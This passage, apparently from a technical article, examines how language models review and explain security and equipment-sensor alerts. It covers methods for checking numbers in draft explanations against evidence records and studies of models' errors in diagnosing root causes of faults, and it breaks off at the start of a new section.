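Newer models have done much better on some alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on security alerts from two datasets of network traffic. The alerts from the first dataset comprised 50 genuine alerts and 50 false alarms. GPT-5, from 2025, labelled 98 of the 100 correctly and accepted none of the false alarms as genuine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 96 correctly. The older GPT-4o-mini labelled 75 correctly and accepted 18 of the false alarms.

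The second dataset had only 35 alerts, 30 of them false, so a reviewer who rejected everything would be right 86% of the time. GPT-5 scored 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89%, judging only one more alert correctly than rejecting everything would. GPT-4o-mini accepted 16 of the 30 false alarms. Not all language models are this permissive, but average accuracy can hide the problem when most alerts are genuine.

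### Real events, wrong verdicts

A strict reviewer can dismiss alerts that deserve attention. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had Gemini 4 review alerts in a simulated company network. The model could close an alert it judged harmless, and no analyst would then see it.

| | Before review | After review by Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 3.3 |
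| Precision of the remaining alerts | 57% | 88% |
| Share of all attacks with an alert | 53% | 37% |

Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown part of an attack. Some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found were left with no open alerts. An analyst who saw only the remaining alerts would see the higher precision as a success.

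No answer in these tests cited an event missing from the evidence. Requiring citations would therefore not have corrected the verdicts on the 12 attacks, because the model cited real events and still reached the wrong verdict. The oil-well assistant poses a similar risk when it wrongly objects to correct fault names, but an operator who sees a wrong name still knows that something happened.

Canale then revised the system to limit which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went directly to analysts, as did certain rare, severe signals. Gemini 4 could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The model left at least one alert open for each of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

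Much of this improvement came from better detection before the review. Replaying the same alerts without the limits on closing them missed four more attacks but produced 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks even with the limits in place. A fixed policy can reduce the damage from a wrong verdict, but it depends on a risk score that is sometimes wrong.

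### Silence, prose and the bare record

Withholding an explanation is less drastic than closing an alert, because the operator still sees that the detector fired. Whether to add prose depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what the prose would change. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is real, $B$ the benefit of explaining a real anomaly and $C$ the harm of explaining a false alarm. An explanation is worth adding when

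$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At the 12.5% precision of the SMD alerts, the benefit must be more than seven times the harm. At the router's average of 16.9%, it must be about five times the harm, and at 51.2% the two need only be about equal. The benefit may be large if the text saves an engineer half an hour of searching logs, but it may also be small, since participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues did not make better decisions with explanations. A wasted pump inspection costs much less than an unnecessary plant shutdown, so the same precision can justify an explanation in one place and not in another.

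The rule becomes harder to apply when the explanation is supposed to help someone decide whether the alert is real. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) compares five policies for explaining the output of a program that looks for attacks on internet-connected devices:

- Explain every prediction.
- Explain only predicted attacks.
- Explain only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%.
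- Explain both predicted attacks and uncertain cases.
- Explain predicted attacks and any apparently harmless case above a low risk threshold.

The policy of explaining uncertain alerts is nearly the opposite of the ICML router's policy, which is to explain alerts only when the detector's evidence is strong. Explaining uncertain alerts makes sense if explanations help people tell real attacks from false alarms. But if explanations mainly make people agree with the detector, they could do the most harm in uncertain cases.

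The low risk threshold is meant to catch attacks that the detector missed, which a router cannot recover if it receives only alerts. It was set to cover about 95% of the missed attacks in separate validation data. For the random forest, one of the detectors, this meant explaining any case with an attack probability above about 1.1%. A fluent explanation of a possible attack would be a poor fit for a case that the detector rated almost certainly harmless.

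For doubtful cases, a system can show the evidence record without generated prose. Ordinary code can put the record's main entries into a fixed template, producing a line such as "Bearing temperature: 61.0 to 67.0 °C; vibration: stable." The language model could still write an explanation if the operator asked for one.

The record can also include how often similar alerts have been right, such as "About one in eight past alerts was a real fault." The operator can't learn this from a description of the temperature, even an accurate one. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. The figure has to come from inspected alerts and should include those without explanations, because otherwise it would describe only the alerts that the router selected.

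Operators may still find a bare record less helpful than prose. In a user study by Pourghasem, 12 people compared two explanations of how a classifier had recognised activities such as walking from motion-sensor data. A fixed template listed the most influential readings, and Llama-3-70B described them in ordinary prose. The participants preferred the model's text in 77.8% of responses.

The nine participants who were not experts in explaining AI models also rated the prose as more faithful than the template, even though the template was faithful by construction, since a program had filled it directly from the calculated influences. Pourghasem suggests that people may have judged the template less faithful because it was less clear. Operators who prefer a written diagnosis to a bare record could also be mistaking clarity for faithfulness.

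## Checking a draft explanation before it is shown

Once a system decides to explain an alert, a verifier can compare the draft with the evidence record before an operator reads it. The verifier may be a second language model or ordinary code that applies fixed rules. It can approve the draft, send it back for rewriting or delete whatever it can't confirm.

Condition Insight Agent, a maintenance assistant by O'Donncha and colleagues, who are mostly from IBM, includes a check of this kind. Companies have used the assistant on working equipment. In December 2025, IBM added support for a product called Maximo Condition Insight to its maintenance software (IBM, 2025). IBM says the product summarises meters and alerts in seconds and matches an asset's condition to failure modes.

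### From work orders to a condition label

Condition Insight Agent draws on three main kinds of data. Work orders are free-text records of past problems and repairs. Meter data consists of occasional readings, such as a temperature or a machine's total running hours. Failure-mode tables, which engineers write, list how each component can fail. The names in these sources often don't match, so the system never passes the data directly to the language model, and code first turns it into an evidence record.

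For work orders, the code counts and groups recurring symptoms, repairs and outcomes. For meters, the calculation depends on what the meter measures. A temperature or pressure reading $v_i$ gets a z-score based on the mean $\bar{v}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the meter's history:

$$z_i = \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{s}$$

The code flags readings with large z-scores and abrupt changes from one reading to the next. These checks don't suit running hours, because the latest total is always the highest. For such meters the code checks the increments, $\Delta_i = v_i - v_{i-1}$, instead. A negative increment means someone reset the counter, and an unusually large one means the machine ran more than normal. A long series of increments near zero means the machine or its counter stopped.

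This z-score differs from the pump's because the history includes the unusual readings themselves, so one extreme reading raises the standard deviation used to judge it. With $N$ readings, no z-score can exceed $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$, which is 2.85 for ten readings. If the threshold were 3, a meter with ten monthly readings could never exceed it, however hot the machine became. O'Donncha and colleagues do not state their threshold.

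The code then links work orders to failure modes. It converts each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and finds the matching $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T \ge 0}\; C \cdot T - \varepsilon H(T) + \rho_1 \mathrm{KL}(T\mathbf{1}, w) + \rho_2 \mathrm{KL}(T^{\top}\mathbf{1}, m)$$

Each entry of $T$ is the share of a work order that the code assigns to a failure mode, and $C$ holds the squared distances between work orders and failure modes. The first term therefore favours close matches, and the second favours spreading a work order over several failure modes. The last two terms compare the assigned totals with the original weights of the work orders, $w$, and failure modes, $m$. They penalise unmatched weight but allow it, so a work order about a broken door handle need not count towards any pump fault.

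A close match means only that two texts are about similar things. For example, "Checked for bearing wear, none found" may well closely match "bearing wear". A match can suggest a hypothesis, but someone still has to read the work order.

The language model receives the finished record and writes an overall condition, an explanation, key insights, recommendations and a confidence level. The condition must be "Normal", "Needs attention" or "Not enough data". The prompt confines the model to the record and lists the criteria for each label, such as delayed work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and meter anomalies.

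Separate code labels the asset using the same criteria and compares the result with the model's label. O'Donncha and colleagues use disagreements to find reasoning errors and improve the prompt. They also report that the verification loop revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions, but they describe only the label comparison in detail. That comparison cannot catch a false statement in a draft whose label is correct. For example, the code and the model could both label the invented pump "Needs attention" while the draft falsely claims that vibration rose sharply.

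### What the rise from 0.70 to 0.91 measures

O'Donncha and colleagues compared five versions of the system. GPT-OSS, an open model from 2025, wrote the drafts, and Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, rated each statement's factuality from 1 to 3. They counted statements that scored 1 as unsupported.

| Input | Prompt | Unsupported statements | Specific statements | Agreement with the rules | Insights per asset |
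|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Open | 21.4% | 20% | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| Record of work orders and asset profile | Open | 0.7% | 64% | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| Full record | Open | 0.3% | 66% | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Record of work orders and asset profile | With criteria | 0.2% | 68% | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| Full record | With criteria | 0.8% | 71% | 0.91 | 3.3 |

The biggest improvement came from replacing raw data with the full record, which cut unsupported statements from 21.4% to 0.3% under the same open prompt. Unsupported statements also fell with two other writing models, Mistral-Medium and Llama 4 Maverick, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

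The size of the drop is less certain, because a statement counted as unsupported if the structured record held no evidence for it. A model given raw data could correctly report a detail missing from that record and still have the statement counted as unsupported. The low rates may also exclude some exaggerations. If vibration rose only slightly, a judge might still give "vibration rose sharply" a 2, and the statement would not count as unsupported.

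Adding the criteria to the prompt raised agreement with the rules from 0.70 to 0.91 on the full record. Agreement is the share of assets for which the model and the code chose the same label. Both figures appear in the text and table of the published paper, but the table in the March preprint by O'Donncha and colleagues has 0.89 instead of 0.91.

The prompt and the scoring code contain the same criteria, so this is not independent evidence that the diagnoses are correct. With the open prompt, the model had to choose a label without knowing the standard, and it applied the criteria more consistently once the prompt included them. If an asset has a damaged bearing but no alert, delayed work order or odd reading, the rules label it "Normal", and a model that follows them perfectly makes the same mistake.

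Suppose the rules give the right label to 80 of 100 assets. A model with 0.91 agreement labels nine assets differently from the rules. It gets 89 labels right if all nine changes correct the rules' mistakes, and 71 if all nine replace correct labels. A model with 0.70 agreement could get anywhere from 50 to 90 right. The model with lower agreement could therefore be more accurate, and only inspections of the equipment could show whether it is.

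The comparison also doesn't measure what the verification loop adds, because the loop was active with both prompts. Agreement stayed below 1, so either the loop did not simply overwrite the model's label with the code's, or the researchers scored the labels before the loop overwrote them.

The two case studies contain no inspection results either. In the first, maintenance staff used the system inside their usual software, with incomplete records and no automated actions. The second covered about 1,500 assets of 16 types at 14 sites. The system labelled a "substantial portion" of them "Not enough data", which suggests that it often withheld a conclusion when evidence was thin. Staff sometimes overrode its conclusions, mainly because they knew about local conditions or planned changes. The studies show that the system can run on real maintenance data, but not how often it identified the right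 fault.

### Checking one number at a time

A check of individual statements can catch errors that a comparison of labels misses. Numbers are the easiest place to start, and a program can check them in six steps:

1. Extract each number from the draft, with its unit and number of decimal places.
2. Identify the sensor, the quantity and the time window that the number describes.
3. Find the value for exactly that sensor, quantity and window in the evidence record.
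4. If the record does not list the value but contains what is needed to calculate it, recompute it and convert the units.
5. Compare the two values, allowing for rounding.
6. Accept the number, correct it or remove the statement.

For a source value $u$ and a number $v$ written with $d$ decimal places, a suitable rounding tolerance is

$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

A draft that gives 67 °C is acceptable if the source value lies between 66.5 and 67.5 °C, but one that gives 67.0 °C is acceptable only if the source value lies between 66.95 and 67.05 °C.

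The next table applies the procedure to six possible sentences about the pump.

| Sentence in the draft | Value for that sensor, quantity and window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Mean bearing temperature rose to 67.0 °C." | 67.0 °C | Accept |
| "Bearing temperature rose by 10%." | (67.0 − 61.0) / 61.0 = 9.8% | Accept |
| "Bearing temperature rose by 10.8 °F." | 6.0 °C × 1.8 = 10.8 °F | Accept |
| "Vibration reached z = 4.0." | 0.5 | Reject |
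| "Before the event, the bearing averaged 67.0 °C." | 61.0 °C | Reject |
| "Motor current climbed to 48 A." | None | Remove |

A search for the number 4.0 alone passes the vibration sentence, but a check that includes the sensor finds 0.5 and rejects the sentence. The number-only search also passes 67.0 °C as the baseline temperature. It rejects two true sentences because 10% and 10.8 °F do not appear in the numbered record.

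When the program recomputes values, it has to distinguish readings from changes, because a temperature of 6.0 °C equals 42.8 °F, but a rise of 6.0 °C is a rise of 10.8 °F. It should also calculate from unrounded values. The vibration means of 2.1 and 2.2 mm/s could be rounded from 2.149 and 2.151, which is a rise of 0.1%, or from 2.051 and 2.249, which is a rise of 9.7%.

If a sentence is rejected, it is safer to return the draft to the model with the reason and check the new version from the beginning than to have the program correct the sentence. The program could change "Vibration reached z = 4.0" to "Vibration reached z = 0.5" or to "Bearing temperature reached z = 4.0". Both are true, but the program can't tell which one fits the rest of the paragraph. If the next sentence blames the high vibration on a worn bearing, neither correction fixes that sentence.

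This procedure skips "Vibration rose sharply" because the phrase contains no number. A program could check some phrases like this by comparing them with the labels in the record. For example, "rose sharply" would require a large increase, but vibration is labeled stable in the record.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

The error rates below come from research papers and company filings. None was measured on explanations of sensor data, where the records are smaller and the wording is different, so the rates may not apply there.

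In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents, which run experiments and report the results. Human annotators traced 211 reported results to the agents' files and found no proper support for 53 of them. Only six of the 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. One paper, for example, gave 1.57 as a multiplier for computing cost, but the matching entry was a time of 1.57 seconds.

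A simple search for the number therefore accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results. To do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares words. Let $C$ be the set of meaningful words around a number in the paper and $E$ the set of words that label a matching entry in the files. The checker scores the match by

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The score rises with the number of shared words, and the denominator lowers it for long, generic descriptions that share words with almost everything. The best match must score at least 0.12.

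The checker also repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers substituted into the same sentence. For 4.0, the decoys run from 3.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.2, excluding 4.0 itself. If any decoy matches as well as the original number, the original match may be a coincidence, so the original must match better than all ten. Adding this test reduced the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker approved from 18.9% to 1.3%.

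With both tests, the checker confirmed 85 of the 211 results, and annotators found support for 78 of those 85. But after adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that it confirms only about a third of supported numbers. Between 57% and 72% of the results it did not confirm were supported. The researchers therefore treat "not confirmed" as a reason for human review, not as a finding that the number is wrong.

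This checker would be a poor choice for the pump. It could compare the false sentence "Vibration reached a z-score of 4.0" with an entry labelled "bearing temperature z-score". If the meaningful words are "vibration", "reached" and "z-score" in the sentence and "bearing", "temperature" and "z-score" in the label, the two share one word out of five. The score is $1/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{3}) = 0.26$, well above 0.12, and none of the decoys occurs in the numbered record, so the checker would approve the sentence. Word overlap is useful for thousands of files with unpredictable labels, but a sensor record has a field for the sensor's name, and a program can require that field to match. The checker also ignores whole numbers, so it would miss the invented 48 A.

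*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) separates the same kinds of error in answers about company filings. Its scoring program gives each number three verdicts. The value verdict covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding verdict covers whether the number belongs to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope (one firm or a whole group, for example). The support verdict covers whether the cited document is authoritative and backs the claim.

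In one example, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held. It answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645. The answer passes a check on value but fails a check on binding, because the number belongs to the wrong holder. For the pump, a binding check would cover the sensor, the statistic, the time window and the unit.

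| Model | Passed on value | Passed on binding | Right number, wrong meaning, as a share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 67.5% |

These recent models rarely miscopied a number. Most of their failures were numbers that passed on value but failed on binding. The scoring rules account for some of these, because they also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding failure. Without those cases, the shares of failures that passed on value but failed on binding fall to between 54% and 72%. On questions about groups of firms, about 91% of the numbers passed on value and fewer than half passed on binding.

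The scoring program made mistakes too. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the claims and found that about 20% of those marked as binding failures were correct, while about 5% of those marked as passes were wrong. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in an earlier version of the program, the binding pass rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. A developer whose verifier rejects a quarter of all statements should therefore test the verifier before concluding that the statements are wrong.

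The value verdict also ignores plus and minus signs and factors of a thousand, leaving scale errors to the binding verdict. A sensor check that did the same could pass "bearing temperature fell by 6.0 °C" even if it had risen by that amount. In the filings, 20 of the 350 changes that passed on value had the wrong direction, though the binding check caught all 20. A check on machine data should compare the sign of a change from the start.

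*NumTrace* can't screen drafts in daily use because it relies on reference answers prepared in advance. An evidence record makes screening easier for sensor explanations, since code has already stored each value with its sensor and window.

### When the check deletes a true number

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Before drafting, the language model receives a list of the values it may report. After the model writes the draft, a program compares every number in the results tables with a registry of measured values, allowing a difference of 1%, and replaces any number it can't match with dashes.

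Ma and colleagues give no overall error rate for this program, but they describe several failures. In one, a bug in reading commas turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and wrongly blanked 24 values in a single paper before they fixed it.

Another failure came from checking a paper's tables but not its text. The abstract of a paper on bacterial growth gave a measured rate of 0.4678 per hour, but the matching table cell was blank. One blank cell was bolded as the best result. A language-model judge gave the paper 5 out of 10, lower than the 6 it gave a competing paper that had no measurements and made no claims. An explanation of an alert could have the same problem if a program removed "Vibration was stable (z = 0.5)" but kept a later sentence beginning "Because vibration was stable".

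A 1% tolerance is also unsuitable for many sensors. For a bearing at 67.0 °C, it allows an error of 0.67 °C, about a ninth of the rise. If the system stored the same temperature in kelvin, the tolerance would allow an error of 3.4 degrees, more than half the rise. A tolerance based on the number of decimal places does not have this problem.

The registry includes rounded values, percentages and some arithmetic combinations, and the program, as Ma and colleagues describe it, compares each cell with the whole registry. A real value from the wrong experiment could therefore pass. The program also doesn't check statements about methods. One SAGE paper named the Friedman-1 dataset when the experiment had used California Housing.

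Ma and colleagues suggest filling the tables directly from the registry, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values from result files instead of having a model retype them. For the pump, the model could write "Mean bearing temperature rose to [E2: event mean]", and code would insert 67.0 °C. This rules out copying errors. The model could still cite the wrong entry and write "Vibration reached z = [E2: z-score]", but a program can easily reject that because E2 belongs to the temperature sensor.

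### Fixed checks and a second model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier. For each number, they gave it the surrounding text, the annotators' written guide and the three best-matching entries from the files. The next table compares the methods on the 211 labelled results. The last figure is calculated from a published rate of 95%.

| Verifier | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Supported numbers not accepted, of 158 |
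|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 50 | 0 |
| Word overlap, no decoys | 8 | 63 |
| Word overlap and decoys | 7 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | About 8 |

The fixed checker let through far fewer unsupported numbers, but it failed to confirm about half of the supported ones. The true share it fails to confirm is higher, because the sample contains more approved numbers than a random one would. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed nearly all the supported numbers but accepted more than a third of the unsupported ones. It was weakest on the most common error, real values from the wrong source, which accounted for all 19 of the unsupported numbers it accepted.

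The practical effect of these rates depends on how many numbers are wrong before the check. Suppose drafts contain 1,000 numbers, 50 of which are unsupported.

| | Fixed checker | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers shown to operators | 7 | 18 |
| Supported numbers held back | 481 | 48 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 92% | 60% |

Under either verifier, most rejected numbers would be correct. A system that withheld the whole explanation after one rejection would therefore withhold many explanations whose numbers were all supported. If errors are independent, the second model would reject at least one number in 23% of paragraphs with five supported numbers, and the fixed checker would do so in 97%.

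A fixed check on a sensor record should confirm many more numbers than the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested. They looked at 37 supported numbers that it had missed. In 18 cases it had picked the wrong entry, and in 13 it had found the right one but scored the word overlap slightly too low. A record with named fields avoids most of this guesswork. The program still has to work out which sensor a sentence refers to, which is hard for sentences such as "It then rose by another 2.0". Requiring a label such as E2 after each statement makes that easier.

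The two methods can also work together. On 129 results not used in tuning, both verifiers accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. But requiring both approvals would have left out 43 of the 94 supported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead suggest letting the fixed checker confirm what it can and using the second model to sort the rest for human review. When Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a number that the fixed checker had not confirmed, it was right 80% of the time. If nobody is available to review an alert at night, the system can leave out the unconfirmed sentence and show the relevant line of the record instead.

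The second model was not fully independent of the fixed checker here, because it was given only the three entries that the checker's search had chosen. If the right entry was not among them, the model had little chance of finding it. A pump's record is short enough to give the model in full.

A language model can also check wording that a number check ignores, such as "sharply" or "at the same time". Accuracy depends on the model, and the mostly small judge models that Sivalingam and colleagues tested made many mistakes. Results were more encouraging when Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare written reasoning with the readings. A person who judged 240 of the same numerical claims without seeing the model's labels agreed strongly with it. This study is closer to sensor explanations than the tests on papers and filings, but it used answers to set questions, not alerts from working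 machines.

Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to skip recommended actions and any claim that the series alone could not verify. A verifier with those instructions would check the claim that the pump's temperature rose 6.0 °C but skip the claim that "the lubrication failed".

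## From correct readings to a wrong cause

A number check can confirm that the pump's bearing temperature rose by 6.0 °C, but the operator also wants to know why. Several faults can cause the same rise, and measuring it more precisely will not tell them apart.

### Two causes for one temperature rise

In this invented example, an engineer suspects that the bearing lacks grease or that the pump is working against a heavier load. The two causes would have the following effects.

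| Reading | Bearing lacks grease | Heavier load | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature | Rises | Rises | +6.0 °C |
| Vibration | Hardly changes at first | Hardly changes | Stable |
| Motor current | Hardly changes at first | Rises clearly | No sensor |

Both causes fit everything in the record, and only the motor current would separate them. Bayes' rule shows how much a reading $r$ should shift the odds between lack of grease, $G$, and a heavier load, $L$:

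$$\frac{P(G \mid r)}{P(L \mid r)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(r \mid G)}{P(r \mid L)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the reading. The overdue greasing in the maintenance log would raise these odds. The second fraction compares how well the two causes predict the reading. If they predict a 6.0 °C rise equally well, this fraction equals 1 and the reading does not change the odds.

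Suppose an electrician clamps a meter around the motor cable and finds a normal current. If that reading is 90% likely when the bearing lacks grease and 10% likely when the load is heavier, even odds become nine to one in favour of lack of grease. These odds compare only two causes, and a faulty temperature probe would also leave the current normal.

A high current would be harder to interpret. A heavier load could be raising the current and heating the bearing, but a bearing so dry that it has begun to bind could also do both. The correlation between current and temperature could be the same in either case. Timing may not help either, because current responds at once while metal takes minutes to warm, so the current would rise first in both cases. The engineer could run the pump at a known, lower load. If the current is still above normal for that load, a binding bearing becomes more likely.

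A fault label can also fail to identify the cause. For the oil wells, the label "flow instability" described a symptom of other faults.

### Cloud failures with the alerts already computed

Large cloud services are a good test of causal reasoning because a fault in one component often triggers alerts in others. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on faults that engineers had deliberately introduced into two such systems. One had 24 components and five types of fault, and the other had 60 components and 15 types.

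Ordinary programs first turned the raw measurements into alerts, for example when a value moved more than three standard deviations from its mean, so the models did not have to read the measurements themselves. The models could also consult a map showing which services called each other and which machines they ran on. Each answer had to list three hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type, the path by which the fault spread and a justification.

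The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, the model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered at once. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up with tools. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and revised it after each step. The table shows how often the simplest design's first hypothesis was right.

| Model | Smaller system: location | Type | Both | Larger system: location | Type | Both |
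|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 24% | 5% | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31% | 42% | 27% | 7% | 7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36% | 42% | 31% | 7% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 40% | 25% | 3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 34% | 42% | 26% | 3% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Command R+ 104B | 29% | 38% | 21% | 3% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 0.1% |

On the larger system, the models were barely better than chance at naming the type of fault. Tools raised the best score for location and type together only to 3.5%. Small models often failed to finish under Plan-and-Execute, with errors in 87.3% of Qwen 3 4B's runs.

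Random guessing is also a lenient baseline for the fault type. Three types account for 116 of the 152 faults in the smaller system, so listing those three every time would include the right one in 76% of cases. The best combination of model and design scored 73%. On the larger system, a fixed list would score 29%, compared with 25% for the best model. Although the models had no information about how common each type was and could use the same type in more than one hypothesis, these scores are weak evidence that they diagnosed the faults.

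A wrong hypothesis could still include a plausible path. With ReAct on the larger system, 54% of Llama 3.3's first hypotheses gave a path that existed on the map, but only 0.3% had the right location and type. The path check tests only whether the connections exist, not whether the fault travelled along them.

### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell and colleagues read samples of the models' working and sorted the mistakes into 16 kinds, in three groups:

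- **General:** inventing evidence, claiming causes without support, relying on insufficient evidence, putting events in the wrong order, fixing on one idea too early, drawing invalid inferences and contradicting oneself.
- **Specific to diagnosis:** misreading a metric, blaming the component that reported a symptom, singling out one copy of a service without evidence against that copy, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
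- **Procedural:** keeping a belief after contrary evidence, treating imagined tool results as real, speculating at length, repeating earlier steps and making arithmetic errors.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, then checked 3,073 answers and their working for these mistakes. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its assessments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). The next table shows how often mistakes involving evidence occurred, with arithmetic errors for comparison.

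| Mistake | Answer at once | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Unsupported causal claim | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Invented evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Misread metric | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Events in the wrong order | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Arithmetic error | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

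The University of Waterloo's project summary, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, lists invented evidence and insufficient evidence as the most common failures. But in these figures, unsupported causal claims were more common than invented evidence in all three designs. Arithmetic errors were rare, so a program that only rechecked calculations would have caught few of the mistakes.

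One flawed hypothesis out of three was enough to count toward the rates, so they do not translate directly into the share of bad hypotheses. The researchers noticed that models often stretched to fill the second and third places. GPT-5 was told to skip most other checks on a hypothesis once it found invented evidence, which would lower the rates for those other mistakes. Plan-and-Execute may look better partly because many of its runs failed before producing hypotheses.

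A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when the model made any of four mistakes: fixating on one idea, repeating earlier steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily or keeping a refuted belief. Insufficient evidence was associated with slightly better answers, probably because the scoring counted an answer as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any was poorly supported.

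Removing the measurements made the models worse at locating faults, and removing the logs made them worse at naming the type of fault. But removing the alerts about calls between services often improved the results. Riddell and colleagues found that the models concentrated on those calls and overlooked other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

### The same incident, a different diagnosis

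A model can also diagnose the same incident differently from one run to the next. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran ReAct agents three times on each of 35 simulated computing incidents. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models, found the faulty component in at least one run for 89% of the incidents, in at least two runs for 74%, and in all three for only 51%.

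With three runs per scenario, the average of these three shares is the accuracy of a single run, about 71%. In 38% of scenarios, whether the operator got a right or wrong answer depended on which run they saw. An operator cannot pick out the correct run without already knowing the fault. Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right, because a model that always answered "disk failure" would give the same answer in every run.

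The agents often failed because they never fetched the decisive evidence, but they seldom ignored it once they had it. When the researchers reordered the investigation steps to run from the symptoms towards the true cause, without adding information, success in a majority of runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model.

### Letting code direct the investigation

Jha and colleagues responded with a system called EoG (Explanations over Graphs), in which ordinary code decides where to look and the language model judges one component at a time:

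1. The code makes a list of components to examine, starting with those that have alerts, recent changes or unusual events.
2. For each component, it gives the model the local logs and measurements, the neighbouring components and any conclusions about them.
3. The model labels the component as an origin, a symptom, healthy or undecided, and can suggest others to examine.
4. If the label has changed, the code puts the neighbours back on the list so that the model can reconsider them.
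5. When nothing is left to examine or the budget runs out, the code reports each origin that has no other origin upstream.

In the paper's example, a flash sale overloads a chain of services until a database runs out of memory. The memory error makes the database look like the cause. On a second analysis, the model finds that incoming traffic is 30% above normal and relabels the database as a symptom, which redirects the investigation up the chain to the sale. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled again.

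A memory leak could have filled the memory on the same day that traffic rose, so the rise does not prove that traffic was the cause. Engineers could check whether the database had kept running through an earlier rise of the same size.

The table compares the two systems by F1 score for identifying the faulty component, since an answer could name more than one component. All four models date from 2025.

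| Model | ReAct, best of three runs | ReAct, majority | EoG, best of three runs | EoG, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |

Jha and colleagues report an average sevenfold gain in the majority score. That is the mean of four ratios, one per model, and two of them are very large because ReAct scored below 9. Averaging the scores first gives about 85 for EoG and 29 for ReAct, roughly a threefold gain. For Gemini 3 Flash, the improvement is about a quarter. EoG still narrowed the gap between occasional and regular success for every model in the table.

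Code had to enforce the procedure for it to work reliably. When the researchers only described it in a ReAct agent's prompt, majority recall (the share of cases in which a model found the faulty component in a majority of runs) was 2.9% for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Removing the step that reconsiders neighbours had a smaller effect, lowering majority recall from 94.3% to 85.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 88.6% to 82.9% for GPT-5.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching systematically.

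EoG relies on a map of how components affect each other, although it can discover some missing links from the data. For a pump, a similar map would need to include the motor, the load, the room and the temperature probe. If the map left out the probe, the procedure could check every listed component consistently and still identify the bearing as the cause when the probe was at fault.

### Hypotheses that list their expected readings

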